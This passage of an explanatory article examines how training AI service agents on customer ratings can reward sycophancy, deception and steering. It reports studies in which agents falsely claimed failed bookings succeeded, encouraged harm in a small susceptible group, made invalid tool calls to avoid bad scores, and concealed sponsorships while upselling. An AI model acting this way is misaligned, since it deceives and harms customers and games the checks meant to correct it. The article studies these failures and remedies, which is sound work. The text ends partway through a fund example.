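The advantage comes from the people who rated the answers, but a majority preference for reassurance isn't enough to create it. Standard reward models work in log-odds, so lopsided verdicts count heavily. Suppose nine in ten reassuring answers beat the truthful one by 60% to 40%, and the tenth loses by 99% to 1%. The average log-odds for reassurance are then about −0.09, which slightly favours the truth. Raters who recognise a terrible answer can therefore outweigh many who mildly prefer a pleasant one. Customers who don't know what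 their policy covers can't provide this protection, because they can't recognise a terrible answer when they get one.

### Do people really reward agreement?

People reward agreement in some situations and correction in others. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake.

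Agreeing with users' mistakes scored higher on average than correcting them for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made the model agree with mistakes more often on those questions and answer more truthfully on the rest. Optimising for what people like can therefore make an agent more honest where people like being corrected. These percentages may not apply to insurance or banking, because the reward models were trained on general preference data.

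*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Meta, gives more reason to doubt that people simply like flattery. It examined three datasets in which people had chosen between AI responses. In one, people chose the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, the largest gap of the three. The smallest gap was 15.8% to 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

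The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral or personal claims. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable response to these claims by 23 percentage points, while annotators for the Community Alignment dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Satisfaction ratings are probably more like the Chatbot Arena votes, because customers also judge answers to their own questions. The Chatbot Arena margin was about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones, though another dataset showed the opposite pattern.

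Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these preferences, so they could not measure how much sycophancy would result. They suggest that developers check which kinds of question reward agreement and rebalance the data before training.

### Training for hearts

Developers rarely train on ratings alone. A firm could reply that ratings add useful information about what customers want, and that other objectives, such as accuracy and safety, will keep the agent from putting approval above everything else. Meta tried such a mixture on its Meta AI chatbot.

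*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply as a training signal. Hearts appear on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and combined it with two reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on expert annotations. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight training gave to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

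| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained both, but in their detailed results, both scores fell when they added hearts.

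The 28% gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%.

The more heavily trained version wrote farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often give one at the end of a pleasant chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. That would be a serious fault in a financial or medical agent, which often needs to ask about a debt or symptom the customer hasn't mentioned.

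The reward model had two faults that matter for service agents. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it gave low scores to some valid refusals because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety model to counteract the low scores. An insurer's agent that correctly refuses a claim would face the same penalty, but there would be no reason to expect a general safety model to offset it, because paying an invalid claim isn't dangerous.

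The results give some support to the reply about mixed objectives. The moderate version lost much less helpfulness than the aggressive one and did not repeat its goodbyes. Across ten other versions of the chatbot, the heart model's scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts each version received from users. A firm could use such a model to predict whether customers will like a new agent before releasing it.

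But each reward model in the mixture scored only answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently did not score the replies Meta used to train for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest that future training should reward hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which would leave an unnecessary goodbye unrewarded.

### Four biases in user reactions

Another Meta team decided against using user reactions as a direct training reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several reactions, including thumbs-up clicks, hearts and whether the user would carry on chatting. It found four biases:

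- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
- They tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common.
- Some kinds of conversation get far more positive reactions than others, so the reward model can predict a reaction from the topic without judging the reply.
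- The user's mood earlier in the chat affects the score of the latest reply.

A service agent's ratings could easily have the same biases. A bank's customers probably give higher ratings to chats about replacement cards than to chats about rejected loans. A reward model that learned only this difference would be useless for choosing between two ways to explain a rejection.

Nie and colleagues instead trained mainly on comparisons by paid annotators. They still used predictions of whether users would click thumbs-up or keep chatting, but as extra scores for ranking possible training examples. User reactions therefore had a narrower role than in the heart experiment, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit biases in those reactions.

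Trained annotators did not remove the risk of optimising too hard. The team's reward models scored version 12's replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but this win rate was only 43.7% on internal prompts. In the live test, one measure of how much people used the characters barely changed and another fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It was optimising for engagement, though, so the extra chatting its successful versions produced does not show that people were better off.

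### When one signal weakens another

Another problem with mixing objectives is that changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together, as in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI, each change in the update, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, had looked beneficial on its own.

Adding a signal reduces the influence of the others even if nobody changes their weights. In Meta's experiment, the weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but its share of the total fell from 70% in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive version. A firm that adds satisfaction ratings to a training mix that works well therefore needs to retest the whole mix.

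OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release, partly by monitoring user feedback. It first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version. The feedback signal that probably contributed to the problem may therefore also have helped reveal it. Users would be much less likely to notice a false answer about insurance cover so quickly.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The equivalent for a service agent would be to test separately whether its answers are correct, and to block a release that fails even if customers like it.

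### The booking agent that learned to lie

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of ratings. In an early one, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users in four settings, including a booking service (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

The booking agent's tool for buying tickets returned an error. Users could not see the error and knew only what the agent told them. They tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned it. In each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones, labelled as positive and negative examples.

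The model had already received safety training, and it behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it began telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all, or to keep asking for details as if the tool had not failed.

Some of the model's randomly varied replies hid the error and got better feedback, so training made replies like them more likely, even though nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. This result depends on customers rating the chat before they can check the booking. That is fairly realistic, since real customers tend to do the same. Feedback given after the trip might have taught the model something very different.

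### Finding the susceptible 2%

In another setting, simulated users told an AI therapist about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some gave positive feedback when it encouraged them to give in. When all users did so, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in general.

Realistically, not everyone would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users to 2%. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement while still behaving appropriately with the vast majority of users. It did so even in a version where the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

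Ordinary checks would often miss this. A firm that read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2%. The trained model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Service agents often have a lot of information about their customers, and models can adapt to personal details even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

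The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that training an agent on feedback can produce targeted deception, but they don't measure how likely it is with a bank's real customers. Language models wrote all the feedback, and the researchers deliberately gave those models weaknesses that an agent could exploit. The main model they trained, Llama 3 8B, was small even in 2024. Similar problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also far less capable than today's best models.

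### Remedies that worked in part

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added examples from standard safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data in one experiment. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on general safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the booking agent from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the agent learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was much worse at detecting this, since a remark about the weather can be good advice.

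That result limits how much a firm can rely on mixing ratings with other objectives. A second objective removes only the faults it can detect, and training on ratings still encourages the rest. For example, checking the booking record would catch the lie but not the discouragement, because a customer who decides not to travel has no booking to check.

A deployed coding agent learned a similar way to avoid bad scores. Cursor, which makes AI programming software, reports that it originally ignored training attempts in which its model, Composer, used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative score. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions can be helpful, so a developer cannot simply penalise them all. Composer's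 scores were based partly on its edits, so the problem isn't limited to satisfaction ratings.

Approval-seeking can also return when an AI judge replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another AI model wrote the judges' scoring guides, which included advice to avoid contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. On average, the trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the guide emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause the problem. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

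Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts points from answers that agree with a mistaken user. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making that agreement more common. For the travel insurer, the penalty would be 1.5 points, which is the rating advantage of false reassurance. The agent would still mislead 10% of these customers, as it did before training, but the rest of the reward would be unchanged.

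The correction is still theoretical, although the researchers cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction depends on detecting agreement reliably, and the agent could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also requires the developer to know when the user is wrong. An insurer can often check that against the policy, but a financial adviser may have nothing as clear to check against.

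### Learning from a memory of ratings

Ratings can change an agent's behaviour without any retraining. Some agents store past conversations with the feedback each one received, and software adds relevant examples to the agent's instructions when a similar request arrives. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a memory could make an agent behave worse.

In one simulation, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and remembered how users had rated it. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-72B, did not change. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten other requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

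This is a single simulated run with only ten test requests at a time, so the sudden collapse may not be typical. The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, an agent saw past actions and the feedback on them, then received a new request. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated a previously successful action in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the customer or the firm. In one case, an agent whose reassuring answers had received good feedback told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths.

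None of the models made these mistakes without the memory, so the past feedback caused them. But the researchers designed the cases to expose the problem, and a real agent's memory would be more varied. Current models may also be better at recognising when an old example doesn't apply.

Excess refunds would show up in a firm's accounts fairly soon. If an agent's memory were full of thanks from customers it had falsely reassured, the problem would be harder to spot, because the memory would look like a record of good service.

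When Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat memories only as a reference and make their own decisions, the average rate of harmful actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A firm could also check whether a highly rated answer was correct before adding it to the memory, but the study did not test this.

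## Do customers notice when an AI agent steers them to a costlier product?

Training on ratings teaches an agent to please customers, but a firm also wants its agent to earn money, and these aims often conflict. Granting every refund would please customers but lose the firm money, and charging a hidden fee would annoy any customer who noticed it. Upselling, or persuading a customer to buy a more expensive product, can achieve both aims if the customer likes the recommendation and never sees the cheaper option. Indian life insurance agents on commission sold costlier policies to satisfied buyers this way, by promising them their money back.

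Some upselling is good service. A traveller with a heart condition may be better off with a dearer policy that covers it. Upselling is harmful when the customer, if fully informed, would have chosen something else. If that other product is worth v₁ to the customer and costs p₁, and the recommended one is worth v₂ and costs p₂, the harm is

(v₁ − p₁) − (v₂ − p₂).

If an agent steers a customer to a $1,350 flight when an equally good one costs $600, the harm is the $750 difference in price. If the customer would have chosen the upgrade even when informed, the harm is zero.

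Firms have a financial reason for harmful upselling even if it doesn't raise the agent's ratings, so ratings only discourage it if customers rate the agent lower for it. That depends largely on whether they notice.

### When the firm prefers the dearer flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. In the system prompt, which holds a firm's standing instructions to the model, the researchers suggested favouring airlines that paid the site commission, but left the model free to put the customer first. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial. The model then recommended one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other.

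Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model still mentioned a sponsored flight and what it left out. The table shows results for five of the models. The last two columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

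| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Concealed the price | Concealed the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive flight least often of these five models, but it almost never disclosed a sponsorship. So a firm can't assume that a model that does well on one of these tests will do well on the other.

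None of the models made false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but they could still mislead by emphasis. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in over 90% of cases, even though the sponsoring airline was chosen at random.

The models also recommended the more expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% of the time, on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time.

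Instructing the model to act only for the customer often made it less likely to recommend the sponsored flight. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend it, often more than 90% of the time, whichever side the instruction favoured. A firm that adds such an instruction needs to test whether it works.

The study shows that many models will act on a firm's mild preference at the customer's expense. No human customers took part, so it did not measure customer satisfaction.

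### Asking for a comparison table

Customers may be able to protect themselves. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten models with openly available weights and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. When the researchers added a short request to the customer's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively.

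The table may have done less than the paper's title suggests, because the request also included an instruction to choose on price. A request for the cheapest flight on an acceptable schedule, without a table, cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. Price is a good criterion for choosing between two similar flights but a poor one for insurance, where the cheapest policy may exclude an illness the customer already has. The researchers also gave the model both flights. A table cannot help if the firm's agent only has access to the firm's own products, or if the customer doesn't think to ask for one.

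Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. They repeated another test from the original study, in which a person in financial trouble asks for advice and the system prompt promotes payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 replies, and the open models in 958 of 1,000. Wu and colleagues had found rates of at least 60% in nine of ten models, while Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of replies. Maier and colleagues argue that only safety training can help, because someone in distress is in no position to compare products. That is plausible, but they did not try the comparison request in this test.

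Their replication also shows that some of these percentages are rough. Three AI judges labelled the same 1,000 flight recommendations, and their estimates of how often the models chose the sponsored flight were 47%, 65% and 71%. Their estimates of how often the models concealed a sponsorship varied even more, at 5%, 33% and 34%. The sharp fall after the request for a table appeared with all three judges. This study did not measure satisfaction either.

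### What human buyers noticed

The best evidence on detection comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The study asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score below is the share of each participant's guesses about promoted books that were right, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

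| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

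People chose sponsored books about as often with chat as with search, until the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. Most people then chose a sponsored book, and only 22% reported any bias. "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning didn't significantly reduce the effect.

The chatbots often promoted sponsored books by making the alternatives look dull. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, while other books got caveats or a flat sentence. These two tactics were the most strongly associated with customers choosing a sponsored book, though the researchers did not vary them experimentally. A customer who reads such a comparison sees the other options but may not realize that one of them would suit them better.

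Salvi and colleagues found that participants in every chatbot group were more satisfied than those who used search, including participants whose chatbot described all the books neutrally. The chat format is therefore a more likely explanation for the higher ratings than the persuasion. Even so, a firm that replaced its search page with a chatbot this persuasive would have seen its ratings rise.

Participants could also swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion (roughly one in seven of those who had kept it) but hardly changed in the search group. Some people who had faced persuasion evidently valued their book less once they knew about the sponsorship, which a survey at the end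 of the chat would have missed.

The experiment doesn't measure harmful upselling directly. The sponsored books were no more expensive than the others on average, and participants weren't spending their own money. People might examine a recommendation more carefully if following it would cost them hundreds of dollars. But steering might be harder to notice with a product like a pension, because most customers probably know less about pensions than keen readers know about books.

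A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that hidden promotion can raise ratings. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. They assigned 179 people to a version with no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a "sponsored" notice. Among participants whose chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the version with unlabelled ads scored highest for helpfulness and credibility. Some participants mistook the advertising links for sources. When the researchers later disclosed the ads, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

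Only about 30 people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain. The ads also did not necessarily lead anyone to a more expensive product. Still, a firm choosing among the GPT-4o versions by rating would have picked the one with hidden ads over both the one with labelled ads and the one with no ads.

People seem to dislike ads mainly when they notice them. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 human judgements of chatbot answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. People tended to prefer the versions where the ad was harder to notice. The study compared answers side by side, so it did not measure customers' satisfaction with a service. But if satisfaction ratings follow the same pattern, firms would have an incentive to make their promotions less obvious.

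Many deployed ads are easier to recognise than those in these experiments. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the first ads in AI assistants are mostly labelled and separate from the answer. A bank's service agent can't separate promotion from its answer as easily when a customer asks which account to open, because the answer is itself a product recommendation.

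### Measuring steering in a travel agent

A firm could check whether its own agent steers customers by using the paired test that Liu (2026) proposes in *TourMart*. The test keeps the traveller and the holiday the same and changes only the message. Sales figures won't reveal steering, because a holiday that suits the customer and one that mainly suits the firm both count as a sale.

An AI travel agent with instructions to maximise commission writes a recommendation for a holiday package. A template provides the comparison, giving only the price, the commission rate and any extras. A second language model plays the traveller. It reads each message and scores how well the holiday seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, how risky the purchase seems and how urgent it feels, each on a scale that runs up to 1. A fixed rule then accepts the holiday if

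value − price + message effect ≥ the traveller's minimum gain,

where the message effect is

budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency).

The rule caps this effect at 5% of the budget in either direction. Suppose a traveller with a budget of £2,000 will buy only if the gain is at least £100, and a package is worth £70 more than it costs. A message that scores 0.5 for fit and zero for everything else adds £30, bringing the gain to the £100 needed for a sale.

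Liu ran the test on 143 pairs and measured steering as the difference in acceptance rates. The commission-driven message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points when a Qwen model played the traveller. With a Llama model, the rise was 3.5 points and not statistically significant, but in a larger sample of 270 pairs it was 3.0 points and significant.

These figures apply only to close decisions, because Liu selected cases where a message could change the decision. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the commission from the effect of lively writing, which might outsell a bare list of facts even when the agent is acting in the traveller's interest. Liu's simulator can produce messages from such an agent, and comparing them with the commission-driven ones would isolate the effect of the commission much better. The test measures acceptance rather than satisfaction, and its travellers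 are simulated, so for now the method is more useful than the numbers.

### Training an agent to win sales

The agents in these experiments followed instructions, whereas *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the effects of training that rewards sales. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini compared two pitches for each product, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. One of the two training methods also taught the model to predict the customers' comments.

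The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the simpler method, the trained Llama model won 56.3% of its contests with the original, which is the 6.3-point gain, and its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. With the other method, it won 55.9%, and misrepresentation rose to 2.60%, which is the 14% increase. Across the 1,024 products tested, misleading pitches rose from about 23 to about 27, which could easily be chance.

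The Qwen model's results fit the paper's argument less well. Its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, although it won barely more contests than before. But misrepresentation rose in all four trained versions, despite instructions to be truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A buyer might discover a false claim like that when the watch arrives, but an invented feature of an insurance policy could go unnoticed for years.

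El and Zou also tested the Llama pitches on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), people said the trained model's version would make them more likely to buy. Misleading pitches were too rare to explain this preference, so the model must have learned mostly legitimate ways to persuade, or at least ways that the misrepresentation test didn't catch. The researchers didn't ask whether customers were satisfied afterwards.

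The claim that harmful upselling earns agents higher ratings is still an inference, because none of these experiments randomly assigned people to an agent that recommended a needlessly expensive product and compared their ratings with those of people who got the cheaper one. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that customers often don't give lower ratings when an agent steers them. Few buyers in Salvi's experiment noticed the steering, and those who faced it still reported higher satisfaction than people who used search.

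### Would competition stop it?

A firm that steers customers badly risks losing them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a platform's survival often depends on how users feel about it, which gives the firm a reason to steer less. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to limit the problem, as they did for air fares, because a customer who can check prices for a fraction of a cent won't pay a large markup for long. People also valued their books less after Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, which suggests that exposure could hurt a firm.

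This argument works well for flights, where the customer can compare two prices for the same journey. It is weaker when customers can't tell that a competitor would have served them better. Competition may make matters worse if firms compete by making their agents more persuasive.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market in which each customer has a personal AI agent that collects offers from competing platforms. This should favour customers, but the platforms can exaggerate how well their offers fit. If nobody checks their claims, it is an equilibrium for every platform to exaggerate as much as possible, because none can gain by being the only honest one. Suppose three insurers offer policies worth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 to a customer on a scale from 0 to 1, and each claims its policy is worth 1. The personal agent can only pick at random,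 so the customer gets a policy worth 0.53 on average instead of the best one, worth 0.8.

Reputation helps in this model. After each purchase, the personal agent learns the product's true value and discounts the seller's future claims by some or all of the exaggeration. If the first insurer claimed 1 and delivered 0.3, the agent could subtract up to 0.7 from its next claim. But the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms, and the customer may do worse before then. In simulations based on Amazon product data, users were still worse off on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

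The model assumes that using a product reveals its true value, which isn't true of credence goods. A customer happy with a poor insurance policy would report a value close to 1, and the insurer's reputation would stay intact. People also buy life insurance or a mortgage only a few times, so they have little chance to learn from experience. Competition could still work if someone better informed did the checking, such as a comparison service that reads policy terms or an official inquiry into paid AI recommendations.

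## Would asking customers later, or asking different questions, help?

A firm could collect satisfaction ratings after customers have learned how their decisions turned out. An agent that gives false reassurance should then get lower ratings, because a customer who was promised a refund will know whether it arrived. The drawback is that the firm has to wait for the ratings, possibly for decades if the decision was about a pension.

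Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait in *RLHS* by simulating the result. Their method worked well for shopping, where results are clear-cut, such as whether a TV has the right screen. It would be harder to use in finance, health care and insurance, where good advice can lead to bad results and vice versa.

### How hindsight simulation works

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) is a form of RLHF that delays the rating. In the shopping version, training goes as follows:

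1. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and asks the agent about three options. The agent can see the products' features but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model simulates the result, and a customer who bought something learns whether it has the feature.
4. Only then does the customer judge the service, by comparing it with the service at a second store.
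5. Training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely.

Another language model plays the customer. Training on immediate ratings is the same except that it skips the third step.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference using two values. Foresight value is the benefit the customer expects after the chat, averaged over what the customer believes might be true. Hindsight value is the benefit of the customer's choice, averaged over what the simulator predicts. The agent can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the customer chooses, because the simulator's predictions don't depend on the chat.

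To measure the real benefit, the researchers gave each customer a utility score:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

Suppose three TVs cost $1,000, $1,400 and $1,800, and only the two more expensive ones have 8K resolution. Buying the $1,400 TV gives the customer a utility of 1, the $1,800 TV 0.78 and the $1,000 TV −1. If the agent falsely says that the cheapest TV has 8K resolution, a customer who buys it expects a utility of 1 but gets −1. At the end of the chat, they may well be happier than a customer who heard the truth and paid $400 more.

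In simulations with Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, customers' average utility was −0.71 after one type of training on immediate ratings, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. After the same type of training on hindsight ratings, it was 0.18.

### What buyers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, half using each version. Participants shopped for a product with a required feature, decided whether to buy and rated the agent from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the agent again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

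| Agent trained on | Rating at end of chat | Rating after result | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The end-of-chat ratings differed by 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.14, so a firm that ran this as an A/B test and looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either agent.

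In the same survey, people who gave the hindsight-trained agent a higher first rating tended to have made a better choice, but there was no significant relationship for the agent trained on immediate ratings. Even if a firm's ratings track outcomes today, it can't assume they still will after it trains an agent on them.

The purchases were imaginary and took about five minutes, and participants chose from a few set questions with prepared answers. The ratings used in training came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate check, its preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios tested. That is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of 80% would still produce ten matches out of ten about 11% of the time.

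### What the agent learned to say

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how training on immediate ratings had changed the shopping agents' language. When Llama-3-8B had information that a product lacked the required feature, it said the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, it said so in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after.

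The researchers found that the model's claims were much less closely related to the probability it assigned to each being true after training than before, so the model hadn't simply become confused about the products.

They also counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric sounds attractive but adds no information, and weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases". Unverified claims have no supporting evidence. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risk. The last two columns of the table show the estimated change in utility when a reply contained each kind, with the other three held constant.

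| Kind of language | Increase in shopping test | Increase across 100 other roles | Effect on utility before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | −0.15 | 0.04 |

Paltering increased the most in the shopping test and became the most harmful. Firms that check only whether each of an agent's statements is true would miss it. The increases were much smaller in the other roles, which the training hadn't covered. The labels are somewhat subjective. An AI judge assigned them, and it matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with each other.

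Training on hindsight ratings improved honesty outside shopping too. Llama-3-8B answered 41% of one set of factual questions correctly before training, 38% after training on immediate ratings, and 52% after training on hindsight ratings. Both models tested are small and old, so a current model might start out more honest and change less.

### Facts and events

The shopping experiments revealed a fact about the product. In insurance, the outcome often depends on an event that may never happen, so even a later rating can reward bad advice if that event hasn't occurred.

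Take the travel insurer's agent from the earlier example, which told 200 customers that their policy covered an illness it excluded. They rated it 4.5, while customers who heard the truth gave 3.0. Suppose the insurer simulates each trip before asking for a rating. In 95% of the simulations the customer stays well and still gives 4.5. In the other 5% the customer falls ill, the insurer refuses the claim and the rating is 1. The average is

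0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.325,

still far above 3.0. If the candid agent's rating stayed at 3.0, about 43% of the misled customers would have to fall ill before false reassurance scored worse. The insurer would do much better to show customers the exclusion itself, because all 200 would then learn that the agent had misled them.

Medical advice has a similar problem. A cold usually clears up within two weeks, with or without an antibiotic. If a patient who received an unnecessary antibiotic credits it for the recovery, a later rating could be even higher than an immediate one.

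### Showing customers what they missed

Customers may also need to know about the options they didn't choose. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulations, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained agent said the $950 model was the only suitable one. The customer bought it and would have been satisfied once they saw that the racks were adjustable, because they wouldn't have known about the cheaper model. A bank's agent could learn to hide a better savings account in the same way.

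The researchers call this limited information partial hindsight. When they tested oracle hindsight, which reveals everything, the agent's ratings matched the customers' utility more closely.

Revealing everything is riskier when luck affects the result, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose funds A and B will each pay one of three amounts, depending on which of three equally likely things happens to the economy.

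| | Slump | Steady growth | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | £110 | £120 | £131 |
| Fund B | £120 | £130 | £110 |

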